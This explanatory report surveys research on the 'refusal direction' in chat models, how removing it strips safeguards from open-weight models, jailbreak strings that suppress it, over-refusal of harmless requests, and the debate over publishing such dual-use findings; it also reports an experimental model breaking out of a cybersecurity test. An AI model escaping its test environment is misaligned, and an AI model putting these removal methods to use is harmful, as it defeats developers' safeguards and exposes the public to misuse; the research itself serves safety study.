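# Refusal directions, the removal of safeguards from language models, and the sharing of safety findings with rivals

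## How models are taught to refuse, and what open weights allow

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text after training on very large collections of it. Developers also train these models to decline requests they consider harmful, a behaviour called refusal. In April 2024, a group of researchers reported that refusal in a range of chat models depends largely on one pattern in a model's internal activity, known as the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gave the full account that June, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it for its main track the same year. The work belonged to interpretability, research into how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. The researchers wanted to see whether interpretability could be useful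 on a real task, and they hoped the result would prompt sturdier safety training. Other people soon used the finding to remove refusal from models that anyone can download. By May 2026, when *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) described the practice, one hosting site listed more than 6,000 models altered this way.

### From base model to chat model

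Developers make a chat model in stages, and the first, pre-training, uses most of the computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text. Whenever it makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that set how strongly one part of the network acts on the next. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of chemistry and programming, but does not consistently answer questions, let alone decline them. Given a request for a defamatory article about a politician, it continues with text that might plausibly follow that request on the internet, which could be the article or another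 similar request.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can talk to. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. People write or select good answers, and the model learns to produce similar ones. If a request is harmful, the good answer is a refusal. In a further step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's own answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the highly rated kinds more likely. After this, the model responds to the request for a defamatory article with a short apology and perhaps an offer to write something accurate instead. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to give answers it would otherwise refuse, and train the model to refuse those too. A newer method, deliberative alignment, has the model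 reason about a written safety policy before it answers, and OpenAI reports that it improves significantly on earlier safety training.

Refusal training mostly leaves the model's knowledge intact. (Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the pre-training data, but that separate safeguard has its own weaknesses.) *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its disposition, which determines how much of that help a particular user gets.

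The article also reports a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 answers that 27 models gave to harmful requests. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of cases they gave a warning followed by the full content. When the testers kept the technical content of a request but changed the stated reason from an openly harmful purpose to research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent. The averages are a poor guide to the best-defended services, because 23 of the 27 models were downloadable and two of those had been deliberately altered to remove their refusals. That mix of models casts less doubt on the effect of the stated reason, which suggests that refusal in many models depends as much on how a request sounds as on what the answer would contain. This also fits the complaint that chatbots refuse innocuous questions.

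*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews a growing literature and describes safety behaviour from fine-tuning as shallow and easy to reverse with more fine-tuning once the weights are public. To investigate why it might be shallow, researchers had to examine the model's internal workings.

### Activations and directions

A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text, change with the text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list, often several thousand numbers long, which later layers build on. People can often interpret patterns across a whole list, but rarely a single number in it.

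A direction is a fixed pattern of this sort, along which a concept can show up more or less strongly. If the list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, the direction is an arrow in that space, and the strength of the concept is how far the point lies along the arrow. To calculate it, one multiplies each number in the activation *h* by the matching number in the direction *v* (scaled to length one) and adds up the products:

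score = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*v*ₙ

Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per token, and a concept's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) scores 5, (5, 0) scores 3, and (4, −3) scores 0, although all three are equally long. The last scores 0 because it is at right angles to the concept's direction.

A list with thousands of dimensions has room for many concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation that scores high for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid", "peak" and possibly "Matterhorn" at once. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formally describes the model's internal state as a sum of arrows, one for each concept present.

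The expectation that concepts take this form is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of its appeal to a 2013 discovery by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues. They found that the lists of numbers representing words in an early language model followed a rough arithmetic. "King" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so a single direction seemed to lead from male words to their female counterparts.

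Researchers later looked for such directions inside larger networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda, who later co-wrote a paper with Arditi, and his colleagues studied a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. They tried to read the state of the board from the model's activations with a linear probe, a simple detector that looks for a direction. A probe that classified pieces as black or white was right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but one that classified them as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent reached 99 percent. The model represented the board along directions, but relative to whose turn it was, and the researchers had first looked for the wrong concept.

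A probe can show that information about a concept is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, since the probe may be picking up something that merely goes along with the concept. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations along the direction and watch the output. In the best-known case, Anthropic researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model's answers turned towards the bridge. A direction can thus be used both to detect a concept and to change the model's behaviour. Arditi and colleagues successfully used a direction to change whether models refuse, and most of the history that follows stems from that result.

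Word arithmetic proved less general than it first looked. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but under 30 percent in a larger one. Some concepts also have a different shape. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, still holds, but it doesn't establish whether any unexamined concept is one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that a concept has a direction is well defined only for a stated model, a stated place in the model, a definition of the concept and a set of test texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that even where a direction exists, it can drift from layer to layer or between languages, and that directions for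 different concepts are seldom at exact right angles, so a push along one may disturb others. Researchers therefore had good reason to look for a refusal direction, but no guarantee that there would be one, or only one.

### Closed and open-weight models

Outsiders can do this kind of work in full only on models whose weights they can get. Access to the weights helps researchers, but it also lets people remove a model's safeguards.

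The developer of a closed model keeps control of the weights and lets people use the model only through its own service, where refusal is one safeguard among several. One filter can screen requests before they reach the model, and another can screen the answers. The developer can also monitor conversations for signs of misuse, close accounts, retrain the model when a new jailbreak turns up, or withdraw the model. None of these safeguards is reliable, and attackers still succeed fairly often, but the developer has a chance to notice and respond.

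An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but the term is loose because the developers usually keep the training data and training code to themselves. The download includes only the safeguards that training has put into the weights. Filters, monitoring and accounts are part of the developer's service, and whoever runs the copy decides whether to rebuild them. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss model card* warned that businesses might need to add their own safeguards to match those in OpenAI's products. It also warned that a determined attacker could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

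So an open-weight developer has to put its safeguards into the model itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes such defences as ones that cannot easily be separated from the model. Refusal is in the weights but fits that description poorly, because research in 2024 found, in effect, that much of it can be removed by removing a single direction inside the model.

A developer also cannot take a release back. A hosting site can delete a model, which makes it harder for casual users to get, but copies remain on other people's machines and on other sites where people have uploaded them. A corrected version protects only the people who install it, and anyone who wants the uncorrected one can keep the old file. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can update it for all users by changing the version on its own servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research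 Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks cross borders as soon as the weights are released, and no government can reverse the release.

The distinction between open and closed models is a little blurred, because some closed services let customers fine-tune a model. Researchers have removed a closed model's protections this way, though the developer of a closed model can then block this method. Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping their most capable models closed, while Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models, favour openness.

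There is a serious case for open weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and public weights let people without that money adapt one to a minority language or run it on medical notes that must not leave the building. Closed models' refusals can also get in the way of defence. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

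Downloadable models have quickly become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Major open-weight releases had narrowed the gap since the report's first edition in January 2025.

### Dual-use findings

In this report, a dual-use finding is one that helps both people who build safeguards and people who remove them. The refusal direction is an example. A developer who can measure it can see refusal weaken under a jailbreak, and may learn how to train more robust refusal. Someone with the same knowledge and a downloaded model can suppress the direction.

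In computer security, the long-standing custom is for the person who discovers a flaw to tell the software's maker and wait for a repair before publishing. This custom depends on the maker being able to repair copies already in use. The developer of an open-weight model has no dependable way to repair copies already in circulation, so a delay can protect only future models, and only if their developers use the time to address the flaw.

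Such findings could be published openly, which would reach every developer but also everyone who wants to remove refusals. Another option is limited circulation, which means sending them only to chosen recipients or delaying their public release. Someone would have to choose the recipients, and the obvious list of leading American companies would leave out many of the developers concerned. In August 2026, according to Mozilla figures cited by Hall, seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. A further proposal is to deliberately share selected findings with rivals, including competing companies and states, on the ground that a poorly safeguarded model endangers people well beyond the country that built it. The choice among these options matters only to the extent that publication has a counterfactual effect, meaning that it changes what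 would otherwise have happened. Secrecy would achieve very little if the people who strip safeguards from models would have found the refusal direction themselves within weeks, or already had another method that worked as well.

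## What the refusal-direction experiments found

Before they found the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues were looking for a circuit, a set of components inside the network that work together to produce refusal. The usual methods for finding a circuit copy a component's activations from a run on one request into a run on another, then check whether this also transfers the refusal. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 post that announced their finding, the researchers recall that these methods gave them the rough outline of a circuit but little insight into how refusal worked.

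In hindsight, it made sense to the researchers that a model's activations were a better place to look for refusal than its components. Models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, and other research had suggested that fine-tuning adds few new mechanisms. It seems mostly to shift activations towards patterns that bring out the desired behaviour.

The new hypothesis was that refusal passes through a bottleneck. Requests on topics as different as phishing, stalking and explosives might all produce the same signal partway through the network, something like "should refuse", which then causes the refusal. If so, removing the signal should stop a model from refusing, and adding it should make the model refuse a harmless request.

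The team tested this on 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Six of the models were Chinese (Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi) and seven were American (Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3). Alibaba and 01.AI had trained their models to refuse through ordinary fine-tuning, while Google and Meta had trained theirs on preferences between competing answers. A result that held for all 13 was therefore unlikely to depend on one company's method.

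### Reading the direction

To find the direction, the researchers ran each model on a little over a hundred harmful instructions and as many harmless ones, such as a question about how long people sleep on average. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. Then they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, a technique called difference-in-means.

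Suppose again that a model has only two numbers per token. Two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). Then:

mean of the harmful requests = (5, 6)

mean of the harmless requests = (2, 2)

difference = (3, 4)

The difference is an arrow of length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives an arrow of length one, (0.6, 0.8), the same direction as in the earlier toy example. We score new requests the same way as before. A request that produces (6, 4) scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8, close to the harmful average of 7.8, and one that produces (4, 1) scores 3.2, close to the harmless average of 2.8.

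Averaging is useful because it keeps what the requests in a set have in common and cancels their differences. If one harmful request in the example concerns fraud and the other burglary, that difference cancels. But anything else that reliably separates the two sets also ends up in the arrow. The chat models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the arrow might stand for harm, refusal, or a mixture. Later researchers worked extensively on separating harm and refusal.

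A real model also yields many such directions, because the researchers can take the averages at different layers and at different positions in the text. They tested the candidates on a separate set of requests and kept the one that worked best for each model. "A single direction" therefore means that one direction was enough, as the method could not show that there was only one.

### Suppressing and adding the direction

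The researchers then tested whether the models use the direction. In one test, they removed the part of the activations that lay along it, throughout the network, while the model processed a request. This kept the score at zero. They gave the models 100 harmful requests in ten categories, from malware to disinformation. Llama-3 8B normally refused 95 percent of them, but it refused only 1 percent with the direction removed. When asked for an article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, the unaltered model declined in a sentence, while the altered model wrote a tabloid exposé. Refusals also fell sharply in the other models.

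The researchers counted refusals by searching each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", but an answer can lack these and still be harmless. One Gemma model, asked how to make a bomb, offered baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which is roughly the recipe for a bath bomb. An answer can also contain a stock phrase without being a refusal. Another model opened by refusing and then gave the outline it had just declined to give. So the researchers also had a separate model, Llama Guard 2, classify every answer as safe or unsafe. For Llama-3 8B, the share of safe answers fell from 97 to 15 percent. Only 1 percent of answers were refusals, and most of the other safe answers were like the bath bomb recipe, in which the model complied but did no harm.

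In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction to the models' activations while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also declined to list some present continuous verbs, replying that this would be "illegal and unethical". The team thought earlier work had already implied this half of the result. Together, though, the two tests make a much stronger case than either alone, because damaging a model almost anywhere might stop it from refusing properly but would not lead it to invent reasons for refusing harmless requests.

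The researchers also found that the refusal direction plays a role in a jailbreak that changes only the prompt, by adding a string of apparent gibberish to the end of a harmful request. In the smallest Qwen model, one such string reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The components that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the words of the request, but with the gibberish present they drew mainly on the gibberish. This experiment covered one string and one small model, so it may not explain other jailbreaks, but it suggests that the direction matters when the model is running normally.

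Llama-2 was a partial exception. In a larger test with 159 harmful requests, the researchers ran each model with and without its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Meta's prompt for Llama-2 told it at length to avoid harmful content. With the direction suppressed, the 70-billion-parameter model complied with only 4 percent of the requests when it had this prompt, against 63 percent without it. The Qwen models complied with roughly 75 to 84 percent either way. Two Qwen models given Meta's prompt still complied with more than 75 percent, so its wording does not fully explain the difference. Written instructions could apparently make Llama-2 refuse by a route that the suppressed direction did not fully control. This result does not fit easily with the bottleneck hypothesis, and the researchers left it for others to study.

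### The effect on other abilities

If suppressing the direction had also made the models stupid, the result would have been much less interesting. Arditi and colleagues therefore compared each model with its altered version on standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects, ARC has school science questions, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people would give a false but popular answer. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by the following number of percentage points:

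| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, scores changed by no more than 1.5 points, some up and some down, and most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Smaller models sometimes had larger drops. Qwen 7B lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K.

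TruthfulQA is different because all 13 models got worse at it. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and a good answer has to challenge them somewhat. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unaltered Llama-3 8B corrected the premise. With the direction suppressed, its answer included a statement that there was no definitive proof, followed by several reasons why a government might hide the truth. The direction may therefore contribute to correcting users as well as refusing them, or the averaging may have included something other than refusal in the direction.

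Anyone who holds a model's weights can make the change permanent.

### What the 2024 experiments left open

The researchers described the paper as an existence proof that such a direction can be found, and said that their method of extracting it was probably not the best. They named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and did not know what it represents. It could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name. They also could not explain how a model gets from a harmful request to the direction, or from the direction to a refusal.

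The largest model the researchers tested had 72 billion parameters. They warned that the finding might not hold for larger models, for the most capable closed models of the time, or for future models trained by other methods.

In an appendix, the researchers examined where the direction comes from. They tested base models, which have had no refusal training, from four of the families. Harmful requests scored high along the chat model's refusal direction and harmless ones scored low. The researchers concluded that the base model already has the representation and that safety training connects it to refusal. If that is right, the direction began as something closer to a detector of harmful requests, and it is less clear what the difference between the two averages measured.

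### Many directions that do the same job

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked whether other directions would work as well. They specified the effects a refusal direction should have and used an algorithm to search for directions that had them, instead of averaging activations. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and suppressing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

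The researchers ran the search on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Suppressing the directions it found stopped refusals about as well as suppressing the averaged ones, and did less damage. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, suppressing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while suppressing the one from the search lowered it only to 56.7. Across the seven models, the drop was on average 40 percent smaller with the search. Much of the earlier drop therefore came from the crude averaging method rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

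The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that stop refusals when suppressed. Suppose two directions at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both do this. If every direction between them does too, including (0.6, 0.8), then together they form what the researchers call a concept cone. The direction (−0.6, 0.8) lies outside the cone because it points partly against (1, 0). This cone has two dimensions, but cones in real activations can have many more. To check a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random and tested each one.

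The experiments found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. As the cones gained dimensions, more of the directions sampled from them had little effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, nothing improved beyond four dimensions. A plausible reason for the difference is that larger models use longer lists of numbers for each token (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one), which leaves room for more separate directions.

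The directions in a cone could still all belong to one mechanism. Directions at right angles don't necessarily act separately in a neural network. Later layers compute new activations from earlier ones, so suppressing one direction can weaken another in a later layer. When the researchers searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the averaged one, they saw that suppressing either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

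They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which suppressing one direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several refusal directions that were independent of the averaged one and of each other. Each had a weaker effect than the averaged direction, but a much stronger effect than a random one. In the small Gemma 2 model, suppressing several of them together had a larger effect than suppressing one, and suppressing enough of them had a larger effect than suppressing the averaged direction. Combining averaged directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way. This is decent evidence that the independent directions belong to different mechanisms.

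An algorithm that searches thousands of dimensions for a direction that works might find one that the model never uses. To check, the researchers built jailbreak strings designed to suppress one of the independent directions through the prompt alone. The strings weakened it, so ordinary input can affect at least this direction. They worked 36 percent of the time, about as often as suppressing the direction inside the model.

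One limitation of the study is that all the searches aimed at the same sample answers and refusals, which the team had produced by suppressing or adding the averaged direction. This may have steered the searches towards variations on the original finding, in which case there could be other mechanisms that nobody has found.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues found more refusal directions but said little about what any of them represents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied that question in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Because models usually refuse harmful requests, it is hard to tell whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal. To separate the two, they collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

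The researchers read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer, after a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by content even when the model's behaviour didn't match it, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests. By the start of the answer, the activations mostly reflected whether the model would refuse, and the same request now resembled harmless ones that the model had answered.

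This gave the researchers two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Directions are commonly compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so the researchers could not tell from refusals alone whether the two directions do different things.

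The team designed a further test in which refusing and judging a request harmful would produce different words. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" if it could not. The model normally answered "No". When the researchers added the harmfulness direction, the answer changed to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, it generally stayed "No". They concluded that the refusal direction makes the model produce words of refusal without changing its assessment of the request.

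The test is stronger evidence that the two directions are separate than it is for that conclusion. In a discussion under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's post about the work, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction's effect may be shallow, directly prompting the kind of words that models use to refuse. "No" is also the correct answer about the cake, so a direction that only pushes towards "No" would leave that answer in place even if it changed the model's assessment of harm. When the question was about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", which fits a push towards a word at least as well as it fits an unchanged assessment. The grouping of the exceptions is better evidence on this point because it doesn't depend on how a question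 is worded.

All the jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal, but with some types the harmfulness signal stayed high. The researchers used this to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activations are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues report that it was right 75 percent of the time on prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 by persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained for this kind of screening. Persuasion was among Latent Guard's best cases, and the two detectors were closer in accuracy over the full range of jailbreaks. The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged after the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, so training a model not to refuse does not necessarily remove the information that a detector would use.

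*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined more closely how refusal relates to moral judgement in four newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The main experiment used OLMo-3 and 42 pairs of closely matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson swapped part of the activations between the two requests in each pair, first a single harm direction and then progressively more of the model's representation of moral content. Swapping more had a larger effect on the model's answers about right and wrong, but the effect on refusal levelled off after the harm direction. Suppressing the refusal direction cut OLMo-3's refusal rate from 25 percent to zero but barely changed its moral judgement scores, which went from 0.75 to 0.73.

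The results for the other models were less clear. Refusal in Llama 3.1 seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, and the Qwen result was inconclusive. In gpt-oss-20b, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, refusal depended on harm, but the reasoning could turn a refusal into compliance or compliance into a refusal. A direction read before the reasoning starts may therefore capture only part of what determines whether such a model refuses.

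In OLMo-3, safety training appears to have built most of the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction in the base model from the same two sets of requests and compared it with the chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was about 0.16, which is above chance but low, and it did not increase during pre-training. Arditi and colleagues had suggested in an appendix that base models already contain the direction, but they studied older models and tested whether harmful requests score higher along a direction taken from the chat model, which is a slightly different question. A weak precursor in the base model could be enough to produce that result, and the direction's origin may also vary between models.

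### Eleven kinds of refusal

These experiments all used harmful requests, but models also decline requests for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen families. Six categories involved safety or content policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two covered requests beyond a model's abilities, including those that treat the model as a person with a body, and two covered requests too vague or incomplete to answer. The last was over-refusal, in which a model misreads a harmless request and declines it.

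The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each category. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Two random directions in a space this large almost always have a similarity close to 0, so directions with a similarity of 0.5 have a good deal in common, even though they are 60 degrees apart. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

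The directions had much more similar effects than these angles suggest. The team assembled 200 requests, half that a model should refuse and half that it should answer, chosen so that the unaltered model got half of each kind wrong. With any one of the directions added, Gemma 2 refused 92 to 100 percent of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100 percent of those it should answer, so its overall accuracy stayed at about half. The researchers compare this to a single control knob that makes the model refuse more often but no more accurately.

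These figures come from strong steering, where the model refuses almost everything and any differences between directions would be hard to see. But refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together under weaker steering, and comparison directions built from random features had much weaker and more erratic effects. The direction for incomplete requests, however, was noticeably weaker in Llama 3, and Qwen refused only about half of requests when steered with it.

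The way the model refused changed with the direction. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human. The one from incomplete requests made it reply curtly that it was confused. Some of the safety directions led to moral objections or professional disclaimers, and others to legal warnings.

Suppressing the directions made the differences clearer. Suppressing the general safety direction largely ended safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the ability and vagueness categories. On a pool of requests drawn from all the categories, no single category's direction removed more than 14 percent of Gemma 2's refusals. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81 percent, compared with about 70 percent for Llama 3 and 87 percent for Qwen. The general safety direction removed under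 2 percent of Gemma 2's refusals in the mixed pool, which is hard to reconcile with its large effect on safety refusals elsewhere. The tests used different sets of requests, which may account for some of the gap. The mixed direction's success strongly suggests that the categories have something in common.

To see what the directions for different categories share, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of simpler features. A few features appeared in all 11 categories. Many others appeared in only one or two, such as those associated with legal disclaimers or with short replies like "I don't understand". The directions appear to be different mixtures of the shared and specialised features, which would explain why adding any of them increases refusal and why each produces its own style. The researchers could do this analysis only for Gemma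 2 and Llama 3, which had suitable autoencoders available, and they make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### What survives of "a single direction"

The claim that one direction is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests has held up reasonably well. In March 2026, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reported a repeat of the suppression test in which refusals of harmful requests fell from 68 to 20 percent and harmless requests were unaffected. That is a large effect for a single direction, but well short of what Arditi and colleagues saw in Llama-3 8B. When the model wrongly refused harmless requests, its activations were much like those for requests it had answered. This fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that such requests resemble refused ones just before the answer begins, so it remains unclear how over-refusal fits into this account.

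Later work has contradicted the claim that there is only one refusal direction, but the original experiments never established it. They showed that removing one direction can suppress refusal, which doesn't rule out other directions with the same effect. Wollschläger and colleagues present their cones as contrary to the earlier work. The cones contradict the hypothesis of a single bottleneck but are compatible with the earlier measurements. If refusal has several partly separate mechanisms, suppressing one should often leave some refusals behind. This would help explain the remaining 20 percent in the 2026 test, and perhaps the refusals that Llama-2 still produced under Meta's instructions.

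The name "refusal direction" is fairly accurate. Zhao and colleagues had reason to distinguish the direction from harmfulness, and Reblitz-Richardson had reason to distinguish it from moral judgement. A model whose refusals have been switched off can still represent a request as harmful while it complies. Joad and colleagues add that the direction for harmful requests does not account for every kind of refusal, though it shares a core with the directions for other kinds.

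Researchers have since found refusal directions in some of the untested models that reason before they answer, including gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B, a model from the Qwen family. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes extracting them from QwQ-32B. Both models are smaller than the largest one in the 2024 study. The leading closed models, which outsiders cannot test in this way, are much more capable than any of these.

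## The case for publishing such findings openly

Arditi and colleagues knew that people could use their finding to strip open-weight models of their refusals. They published it anyway, along with the method, and gave their reasons in a short section on ethics in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post of 27 April 2024. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People could already remove the safeguards of open-weight chat models cheaply, by fine-tuning the models on malicious examples.
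2. The base versions of all the chat models in the study, which had no safety training, were public too.
3. Publishing another method therefore added no new risk.
4. Publication would show how brittle safety training was. This could inform decisions about releasing more powerful models, and it could motivate better training methods.
5. So it was better to publish.

The first premise had good support. The post cites two papers from 2023 showing that fine-tuning can undo safety training. The researchers' method was therefore not the first, though they conceded that it was "even simpler and cheaper".

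Other people had also come close to this method. In the comments, Andy Zou, lead author of a 2023 paper on controlling models through their activations, objected that the paper's public code already included a demonstration of bypassing refusal. The refusal researchers replied that the demonstration covered one prompt on one model, and that they couldn't get a similar approach to work consistently without making the model incoherent. Nina Rimsky, one of their co-authors, had earlier posted a version with the same problem. So if this team had kept quiet, someone else would probably have published a reliable version before long. The ethics section doesn't make this argument, which would have strengthened the case for publishing.

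The second premise supports the argument less than the first. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so anyone who wants a helpful assistant without refusals has to train a base model further. A person who can do that can also fine-tune the chat model, which the first premise already covers. The second premise also depends on developers releasing their base models, and a company can release only the chat model.

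The fourth premise is the most important. A company deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know whether the model's refusals will survive the release, and so does a government deciding whether to allow it. If they wrongly believe that refusals will last, they may release or permit a model that they would otherwise have kept closed, and they cannot take it back. People who want to remove the refusals don't need to be told about the weakness, because they find it by trying. On this view, silence mostly misleads the people deciding about release. The researchers claimed less for their result, calling it "an additional data point", presumably because the fine-tuning papers had already shown that safety training was easy to undo. Their work added an explanation of why it might be so easy.

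### From "no new risk" to a lower bar

Arditi and colleagues wrote in the summary at the top of their post, "We do not believe this introduces any new risks". In the October 2024 revision of their paper, they wrote more cautiously that the work "marginally lowers the bar" for removing a model's safeguards but does not substantially alter the risks of open-weight models. They put the cost of removing the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. They also described the work's benefit as helping to build a scientific consensus about the limits of safety training, which policymakers could use.

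"No new risk" follows from the first premise only if everyone who wanted a model without safeguards was already able and willing to fine-tune one. A terrorist group with a competent programmer might well have been, but a hobbyist with one graphics card and little time might not, and a simpler method could change that. The later wording allows for such people but assumes that they are few or would do little harm. That assumption is about human behaviour, so experiments on 13 models could not establish it.

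### Testing whether interpretability finds anything real

The researchers also had a scientific reason to publish. Interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves, because a network has so many internal patterns that anyone who searches for one that makes sense will find it, whether or not it explains much about how the model works. One check is to pick a behaviour that matters for other reasons and try to change it using what they think they have learned. The post says that the jailbreak "validates our interpretability results" in this way.

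Some readers doubted it, and the discussion under the post is one of the better records of what the finding was meant to prove. The first objection came from a commenter who argued that refusal was the wrong thing to study, because a model that does what its user asks is not misbehaving and refusals mostly enforce corporate censorship. Nanda, who supervised the project, agreed that a lot of the censorship was "dumb" and said the work was primarily interpretability research, not directly safety research. But Nanda expected models would eventually be able to help terrorists make better biological weapons, and wanted the models that companies offer through their own services to be as hard to jailbreak as possible.

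Another commenter accepted that refusal was a real task but did not see what the researchers had achieved. The commenter argued that if fine-tuning removed refusals at least as well, the new method was not an improvement, and its success was no reason to think the underlying ideas were right. The commenter doubted that someone who wanted the most effective way to remove refusals, and who fine-tuned carefully, would end up using this technique.

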